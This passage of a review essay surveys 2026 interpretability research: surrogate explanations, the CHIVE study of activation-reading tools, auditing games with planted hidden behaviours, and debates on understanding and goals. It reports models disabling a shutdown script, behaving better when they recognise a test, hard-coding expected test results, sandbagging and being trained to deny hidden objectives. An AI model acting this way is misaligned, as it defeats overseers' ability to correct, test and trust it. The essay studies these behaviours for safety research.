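Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons, but their own checks weaken this contrast. Much of the agreement on answers comes from both models separating true statements from false ones. Among true statements alone, agreement was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for deletions. Among true statements that both models got right, agreement was lower for answers (0.214) than for deletions (0.559).

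The result on attention is much clearer. Open models attend to very similar parts of a prompt, but this is almost no help in identifying which sentences affect the answer. So similar internals are weak evidence that two models share a mechanism, at least when measured by attention.

The average of 0.451 also includes some prompts on which an open model works well. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage most affected GPT-4o's answer. In the third of prompts where one part of the text most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for picking a sentence by its word overlap. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Choosing prompts on which Qwen was confident didn't help.

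*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result for LIME and SHAP, methods that alter a prompt many times, record the model's answers, and fit a simple formula that scores each part of the prompt. Explaining 50 answers from GPT-4o this way, with 1,000 altered prompts each, would cost over $100. Liu and colleagues ran the altered prompts through cheaper models instead. The resulting explanations had over 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed from GPT-4o's answers, at about 11% of the cost. For exam questions, the cost was 18% to 29% of the original.

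The 90% is relative to the accuracy of a formula fitted to GPT-4o itself. If that formula predicts GPT-4o's answers to altered prompts 80% of the time, one fitted to the cheaper model needs to predict them only 72% of the time. Liu and colleagues also screen the cheap models first, using a statistical test on a sample from the task. They use a passing model's explanation only when that model gives the same answer as GPT-4o. Otherwise they pay for an explanation from GPT-4o.

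The two studies seem to disagree largely because they test explanations differently. Liu and colleagues leave out the cases where the models differ and score whether an explanation predicts the answer. Chlenski and colleagues keep those cases in their main figures and compare the size of each effect, which is a stricter test.

Liu and colleagues also used the cheap explanations to remove unneeded examples from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. On a test of everyday reasoning, they could drop 70.1% of the examples this way, compared with 75.5% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 58.8% by deleting at random.

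An open model can therefore support some claims about which sentences or examples a closed model's answer depends on, provided someone has checked that pair of models on that task. Claims about single words transfer poorly, and similar attention patterns don't justify claims about causes. Both studies used short answers, so they don't show whether explanations transfer for agents that take many steps.

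Neither study tested whether a circuit in an open model also exists in a closed one. It may not, since the certified circuits for recalling capitals differed in size even between versions of Qwen2.5.

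## Whether internal access improves predictions and audits

The value of white-box access is easiest to measure on questions with known answers. One examiner gets a record of what a model did, and another gets the same record plus readings of the model's activations. If the second examiner isn't right more often, the readings added nothing useful.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for the everyday behaviour of language models. Its questions come from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure that looks for odd behaviour and then edits the prompt to find out what causes it.

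### Finding behaviour with a checkable cause

One of the behaviours concerns the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, for example 2 to 9. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one answer in 30 was wrong. Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference. The names "max" and "min" apparently caused the errors.

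CHIVE arrives at such findings in four steps.

1. Give the model thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collect 30 answers to each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers, and write a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single answer.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, collect 30 new answers and count how many show the behaviour.
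4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard the weak investigations.

Because the explanations may be wrong, Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes. They turn these into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out changes in between. For example, renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. The false claims are plausible too, because the agent chose to test those edits. After removing vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

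### Three tools and no improvement

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and one claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. Other predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the studied model's activations.

- A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with a short label for each.
- An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, answered the predictor's questions about a chosen part of the conversation.
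- A *natural-language autoencoder* described the activation at each chosen token in a few English phrases.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the last of these tools. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

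The predictors could read activations but couldn't change them or edit the prompt, because doing either would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
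|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. Allowing more tool calls made no difference. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings, but this did not help either. Scores near 0.8 leave room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

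### Why the readings didn't help

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

Each claim is that something in the prompt causes a behaviour. The tools' output usually included both, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never the link between them. When Karvonen and colleagues had a model search the natural-language descriptions for an explicit statement of the cause, it found one for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the prediction made from the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

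The same tool can help or mislead a predictor. In one case where it helped, Gemma had wrongly explained the expression "*&a5" as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The expression is a by-product of decompiling, which turns a finished program back into source code. The predictor had to estimate whether Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding decompiled code. The tool's descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation throughout and never decompiling, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor raised its probability that Gemma would repeat the mistake from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat it.

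In the other case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the tool, the predictor had identified that setting as the only place "xqc" appeared.

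Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training method permits this kind of error. If an activation can be reconstructed from a description, the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but it can still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, "naming a famous streamer" might identify the activation at "xqc" well even though the model was copying.

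Interventions provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of a model planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changed the word to "mouse", and rebuilt an activation from each version. Shifting the model's activations along the difference between the two made it end the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests can show that a state affects the output, but doubt that the tests can show whether the state is a belief, an instruction or a tendency towards a certain output, because all three could respond to an intervention in the same way.

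### How far the result carries

Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons why the tools might work better for system cards. First, system cards examine more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, and these may have clearer internal representations than the simple behaviours that make up most of CHIVE, such as coding mistakes. Second, system cards often describe what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour.

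Karvonen and colleagues themselves point out that the second reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose a developer writes in a system card that a model considered its bypass of a permission check legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it considered the bypass illegitimate. CHIVE tests causal claims of this kind, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating them as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool with someone who only reads the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

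Another defence is that these tools are for finding hypotheses rather than testing them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, the model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models too old to have seen the published answers. In every case, a model's first three guesses included the cause at least 60% of the time. The harder part is often picking the right hypothesis from a short list, which is what CHIVE tests.

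The study doesn't cover methods that trace circuits through the weights or intervene on activations. Researchers used both kinds of method to build and test their account of the Sokoban network, so the study isn't evidence against that account or others like it.

### Teaching a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000. Each model was given one of its own conversations and had to predict whether a given edit would change its behaviour. On new claims, both came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUROC.

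The training also helped on a task it hadn't covered. The models judged who was in the wrong in a personal dispute after the user had given an opinion, then predicted whether their verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. Afterwards, it predicted one in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model improved less and predicted a change in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

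Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these models had learned to use their own internals. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and, separately, on the same number of claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The outside model is in effect a surrogate, since it learned only from records of behaviour. An earlier study, which used the same two models but a narrower task, found that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. The reason for the disagreement is unclear.

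Training the models to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Auditing games

The same kinds of tools had looked more useful in *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden trait and investigators try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In the first, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was related to exploiting its reward. In the second, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

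Teams of people are hard to recruit and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave an agent chat access to the model with the hidden objective, along with tools for analysing data and activations. The agent found the objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reported that agents with a natural-language autoencoder outperformed those without one on an auditing benchmark, and could succeed even without the audited model's training data.

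When an investigator has several tools, it is hard to tell which one helped, so AuditBench compares tools by adding them one at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught each version its behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described the model behaving that way, then used one of two methods to train it not to admit to the behaviour. This produced 56 models.

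The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one extra tool. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was correct.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with a helper writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the start of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
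| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. But their advantage comes from a second language model that generates many varied inputs, since the same methods without it did no better than chat alone. The comparison therefore partly reflects how much of the investigator's work each tool automates.

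White-box tools helped in some cases. The easiest group of models had learned from documents and had the milder training against admitting what they had learned. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it by about 3.5 points on models with the stricter training, and by 3.8 points on models trained on conversations. The investigator discovered that one model in the easiest group was unusually sceptical of AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included one for AI governance. It succeeded in 15 attempts by continuing raw text with a helper.

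A tool can also produce useful evidence that the investigator misreads. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder listed features about the format of test inputs and outputs, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

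### Planted behaviour and visible causes

Karvonen and colleagues think white-box tools do better in auditing games than on ordinary behaviour because planting a behaviour leaves unusual content in the activations. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for concepts that are active but absent from the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the parameter names "max" and "min", and the investigator has to work out which part mattered. AuditBench suggests this can't be the whole explanation, because all of its behaviours were planted and white-box tools still helped with only some of the models.

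Whether a fact can be inferred from a text also depends on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written or an essayist's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed things that Qwen3-8B couldn't report from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so it had less need of the descriptions.

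This may help explain CHIVE's result, since every predictor was much more capable than the models studied, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B. An auditor that is only as capable as the model it audits may miss more in the transcript, so readings of the model's internals could help more. CHIVE didn't test the tools in this case.

However, Bazzani and Mossing found little improvement on questions about causes. They showed Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used the description of its activations to decide whether the mark had caused the error. Adding activations from more layers and earlier tokens to the autoencoder's input improved most of its other results, but not this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with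 a different prompt.

### A map inside a language-model agent

Reading an agent's internal states can also help to interpret its mistakes. An agent that turns away from its goal may not be pursuing it, or may be wrong about where the goal is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tried to distinguish these possibilities in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a whole grid as text, including its own position, the goal and the walls, and moved one square at a time.

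The researchers first tested the agent's behaviour. It chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It could also fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that this is due to an association between keys and progress in games, but the behavioural records don't show the cause.

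The researchers then trained a probe to predict from the agent's activations what was on each square. It was right for about 70% of squares, and its guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. On this decoded map, 82.5% of the agent's moves were the best available. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the agent's errors come from an imprecise internal picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

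This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Overall, the real grid explained the moves slightly better than the decoded map did, with about 87% of moves optimal. An inaccurate map will also make some bad moves look good by chance, so the 57.9% should be compared with the result for equally inaccurate maps unrelated to the agent's activations. The researchers also couldn't show that the agent uses the information the probe reads. Replacing activations in a single layer at the probed tokens didn't change its moves. Replacements changed its moves only when made in all layers at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or just before the move.

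They also decoded the model's plans. After the model had reasoned in writing, a decoder correctly predicted its next move 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning, when the decoder got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but that baseline is easy to beat because a route often continues in the same direction. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell after the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The model may have been shifting from representing the grid's layout to representing its next move.

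### Explaining long runs

An agent that changes airline bookings can make the mistake that ruins the task long before the failure is visible. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in logs of agents' actions, tool calls and results. They had GPT-5 check each log for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task, without telling it whether the run had succeeded.

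In 50 airline customer-service tasks, the agent lost track of the state in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Only 16 runs had this fault, and the agent succeeded in 37.5% of them, compared with 73.5% of the rest. These percentages imply 19 failures, although the study elsewhere reports 22. In a second set of 33 web tasks, the agent chose a wrong tool in about half of its failures and in none of its successes. But only two runs succeeded, and there would be about a 29% chance that neither had the fault even if it were unrelated to the outcome.

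This method requires only a log and can be used to identify a faulty step in a particular run. A SHAP analysis of the same runs ranked the faults by how well they predicted failure overall, but it couldn't identify what went wrong in any single run. The log might show that the agent used an outdated booking number, but not why it did so when it also had the new one. To establish that the mistake caused the failure, someone would also have to correct that step and rerun the task.

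Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that mechanistic work should supply these missing reasons, but that circuit methods aren't ready for it. These methods work best when two prompts differ in one word and a few components account for the change in the answer. But two steps of a web agent's run differ in the page, the history and the available actions at once. The website can also change between runs, so identical calculations inside the model can lead to different outcomes.

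They illustrate the problem with the web agent that chose actions missing from the list it was given. Restoring the original activations for that list, after corrupting them, affected the agent's choice far more than doing the same for the task description. This shows that the list matters, but not which property of it causes the error. To create matched pairs, they took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action and removed that action from the list. The agent invented an action in only 38% of these cases, and the two runs then diverged too much to be comparable.

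The case study by Aghzal and colleagues only partly supports their argument. An invented action is an error at a single step, and shifting the activations at one layer corrected most of these errors. The failures that worry them most develop over many steps, such as an agent gradually drifting from its goal, and they didn't test any of those.

Aghzal and colleagues also argue that behavioural tests are not enough. If researchers knew how an agent commits to a plan, they could monitor the components involved and intervene before it acts. Aghzal and colleagues want a benchmark of agent runs in which researchers already know what triggered each failure. This would allow the kind of comparison that CHIVE made for single replies, between an examiner who reads only the log and one who also reads the agent's internals.

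## Whether prediction and control amount to understanding

A single change to a web agent's activations corrected most of the actions it had invented, although nobody had worked out why it invented them. Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about whether people who can predict and correct an agent still lack anything if they don't know how it works. They disagree partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

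### Knowing how the parts work together

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook think that prediction and control alone would leave out something important. They want researchers to find a system's *functional organisation*, meaning which parts do what and how they work together. Their argument has three premises.

1. An AI system will meet more situations than anyone can test.
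2. Explanations of single decisions, like those from LIME, don't show what the system will do in a new situation, however many of them one collects.
3. Someone who knows how the parts produce the behaviour can anticipate what the system will do in situations nobody has tried.

One example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If somebody sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this mistake. But CLIP has neurons that respond to both images and written words, and anyone who knows about them can easily predict it.

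The Sokoban network also supports the third premise, because Taufeeque and colleagues used their account of its kernels to fix a failure on a larger board.

It doesn't follow that knowledge of the organisation is necessary. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and opened up the wall, and the CoinRun agent's behaviour alone was enough to predict that it will keep running right in other levels. The chess network's look-ahead mechanism was sometimes a poor guide to the move the network finally played. Kästner and Crook could reply that the chess researchers found only one part of the organisation, and that they want an account of the whole. That is fair, but nobody has such an account of any large network, and a partial one needs checking against behaviour. Kästner and Crook regard the two kinds of work as complementary.

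They also hope that findings will transfer from one system to another, because systems that do a complex task efficiently should end up organised in similar ways. The evidence is mixed. Five Sokoban networks of the same design all developed the same kind of planning kernels, but three versions of Qwen2.5 needed different numbers of heads to recall a capital.

Williams and colleagues defend a weaker position. They agree that mechanistic explanations are valuable for showing how to change a system, but they deny that a network has one true set of parts. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes, for example, divide the same activations into coarser or finer features. This is a defect only if there is a single correct list of features to find, though researchers often treat it as one. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the real level. Williams and colleagues would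 judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and the level that matters most depends on the researcher's goal.

### Judging an account by its purpose

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the right answer depends on the contrast the questioner has in mind. "Why did the mouse go to the corner?" might mean "rather than to the cheese" or "rather than staying put", and these call for different answers. Peter Achinstein treated explaining as something one person does to make another understand. On either view, whether an account of an agent is good depends on who wants it and what they want to know.

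Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a more practical version of this view in late 2025, when it gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues, 2025). The team argues that the aim is to make powerful AI go well, that very incomplete understanding has already helped with this, and that near-complete understanding still looks far off. It adds that researchers easily fool themselves, so they should test their progress on a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that stands in for the real goal.

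The team's work on sparse autoencoders illustrates the last premise. For much of 2024, the team tried to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. It learned little about whether autoencoders were useful, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error implied. It learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

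Nanda and colleagues take their main success story from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour and so cause some of it, but they doubt that this happened.

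In a second case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the team didn't need to examine its internals. This explanation doesn't cover every model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

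Nanda and colleagues sort research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims at understanding. They don't claim that control is a kind of understanding, and they put the Sonnet 4.5 work among the projects that use internals without aiming at understanding. The table follows their scheme, with some examples from earlier sections.

| | Aims at understanding | Aims at something else |
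|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals** | Tracing how the Sokoban network plans | Steering a model, or monitoring it with probes |
| **Doesn't use internals** | Reading a model's written reasoning, or fitting a surrogate to study an agent | Most ordinary machine learning |

The web agent shows how judging by purpose can go wrong. The push served its purpose well until the format of the prompt changed slightly. A pragmatist can answer that the purpose was to correct the agent in ordinary use, which includes such changes, so the push was never as good as it looked. On this view, the stated purpose should specify the range of situations. Nanda and colleagues say much the same about proxy tasks. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would score perfectly on some tests but miss real deception.

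*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues instead that researchers who have to beat black-box methods on a metric will keep the methods that succeed and drop the ones that produced understanding. Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as an auditing game does, or can be a prediction that might prove false. They also report that Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, prefers to explore freely and use objective tasks mainly to check the result at the end.

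The DeepMind team has kept to this programme in 2026. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) audits a language model that generates text by diffusion. The companion post, *How Transparent Is DiffusionGemma and Why It Matters*, reports that the model is about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. Other 2026 papers listed by Conmy, a member of the team, describe probes for use in Gemini and simple baselines for finding differences between models.

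### Whether a short account exists

Some sceptics think the ambitious goal was never realistic. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems like the weather, with huge numbers of parts that interact weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. A model's weights can fill a terabyte, while a person can only hold a short explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, we probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. A shorter account must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

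The proofs about tiny transformers support the claim about compression. The shortest proofs gave much weaker guarantees, largely because of small, noise-like terms in the weights. If these terms already weaken short proofs about a network with one attention head, a short and complete account of a language model seems unlikely.

But a model's size is a poor guide to how long an explanation of one of its parts must be. Kästner and Crook describe a circuit that detects curves in the image network InceptionV1. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its discoverers could explain it in a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, which combine into full curve detectors. One of the discoverers then set the weights of a replica by hand, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original. The explanation can be short because the same pattern recurs many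 times with small variations. The Sokoban kernels likewise do the same thing on every square.

The worry about unusual cases also applies to *representation engineering*, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. It looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. This can work even when nobody knows the detailed mechanism. Removing a single direction from the activations of several models stopped them from refusing most harmful requests. But researchers can't use that direction alone to predict which oddly worded requests a model will fail to classify as harmful. Williams and colleagues add that a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones, so studying a network at a higher level is compatible with looking for mechanisms.

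*The limited upside of interpretability* is even more pessimistic. It suggests that an advanced agent's interactions with its environment may be *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no shortcut predicts them faster than running the agent. This would rule out exact forecasts of everything the agent does, but one might still find a property that always holds, just as one can prove that a paddle never misses without working out each game in advance.

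The sceptics' other argument is that interpretability has produced few useful results. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Months of work identified components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". This is too strong, because *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several improvements that came from it, including better state-space models (an alternative to transformers) after the discovery of induction heads.

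Still, the sceptics and the DeepMind team now hold fairly similar views. A comment under the team's post, apparently by Hendrycks, calls the change of direction "entirely foreseeable". Nanda and colleagues now suspect that networks combine a readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They think researchers have made progress on understanding the structure but very little on the rules of thumb.

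### The case for full reverse engineering

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He argues that a deceptive model would try to look honest, so its behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive. Evidence from inside the model might be harder to fake. Amodei expected such a scan within five to ten years and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

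*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) makes a more general case. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small clue, whereas a proper debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may differ greatly from current ones.

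The Sokoban network supports the comparison with debugging. Its moves suggest that it compares routes by length, and researchers had to edit its memory to show that it doesn't.

It is harder to show that something is absent, as an examiner must do to rule out deception. A comment under Gao's post explains why. Nobody can hold all the details of a large model in their head, so perhaps "full understanding" means being able to answer any particular question about it, given enough time. But to be sure of an answer, one must also show that nothing else in the model overturns it, which means accounting for all the details. The commenter asks how settling for answers that are probably right would differ from the pragmatic approach.

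The methods may differ in how well they hold up when their findings are used to improve the model. Another commenter points out that people using pragmatic methods often find a warning signal and then use it to improve the model, which can teach the model to hide the signal. Someone who understood the underlying cause could correct it instead. This is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't show that complete understanding is possible.

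Gao responds to doubts about feasibility by proposing to measure progress. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers can think of, so Gao would start with weaker tests and tighten them. In 2022 researchers explained how GPT-2 small chooses the right name with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and checked that the circuits still work when everything else is fixed at its average value. But the team trained new models with very few connections for this purpose, so the results aren't directly comparable with the GPT-2 work. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether such models can lead to complete understanding.

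Both programmes are still active. Anthropic's interpretability team published new work on sparse autoencoders in *Circuits Updates* (2026). Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that people can build understandable advanced AI systems, though Goodfire sells interpretability. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that current tools fall far short of comprehensive understanding. Amodei's target for 2027 therefore looks very demanding, especially since the tools tested with CHIVE didn't improve predictions about ordinary behaviour.

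### What it takes to have a goal

Claims about goals need separate treatment, because they may not describe anything inside an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals taking the *intentional stance*. He held that if this reliably predicts what the system does, the system has those beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters. On this view, wanting cheese consists of being predictable in this way, so successful prediction is more than evidence that the mouse wants cheese.

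In CoinRun, "it wants the coin" predicted every successful run in training but failed as soon as the coin moved, which is a problem for Dennett's view. A defender of Dennett can reply that the pattern has to hold beyond the recorded situations, and that "it runs to the right" was always the better description over that wider range. Someone who takes Dennett's stance assumes that agents are roughly rational, so they can also choose between a mouse that likes cheese and a mouse that hates cheese but plans backwards, and would favour the first. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't settle this question without some such assumption. The assumption is least helpful with agents that make many mistakes, because bad planning and a strange goal can look alike.

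*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither an agent's behaviour nor its internals can provide an objective measure of its goals. One behavioural measure, by MacDermott and colleagues, scores an agent by how well we can predict its choices by assuming it tries to maximise a certain quantity. A mouse that always takes the best route to the cheese scores higher for wanting cheese than one that wanders at random.

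To use this measure, someone has to specify the goal, and there are endless possibilities. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Its goal might also depend on whether it can eat the cheese today or only tomorrow. If a second mouse wants the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows.

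Looking inside the agent raises other problems. Two agents might pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one could fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the agent's environment. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese might represent only "something yellow", which picks out cheese only if nothing else nearby is yellow.

To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained a probe to identify a network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, though they allow that the probe may be at fault. That explanation seems at least as likely. These networks sort points into categories and don't pursue anything over time. One could also probably find out which task a network had learned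 by running it on examples of both. If so, the weights do contain the information and the probe failed to extract it.

Other experiments have had more success with narrower questions. Editing the maze network's cheese channels changed where the mouse went, and editing the Sokoban network's path channels usually changed its next push as intended. These results show that particular internal states affect where each agent heads, though they don't reveal *the* goal of either one.

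This suggests a limited reply to Rajcic and Søgaard. Even if there is no objective answer to what the CoinRun agent wants, there is an objective answer to whether it heads for the coin or the end of the level when the two are apart. As with van Fraassen's why-questions, the alternatives have to be stated first. Someone worried about an agent can list the goals that would be dangerous, although the comparison will miss any that nobody thinks of. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goals can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather place agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do, without attributing goals to them. This is a form of black-box testing, and it works only as well as the simulation matches later use.

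The same difficulty affects attempts to find deception by looking inside a model. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that researchers probably first need to know how descriptions such as "it is deceiving us" relate to descriptions of the algorithm. A complete list of a network's circuits would not by itself identify the network's intentions.

### Understood or only approximated

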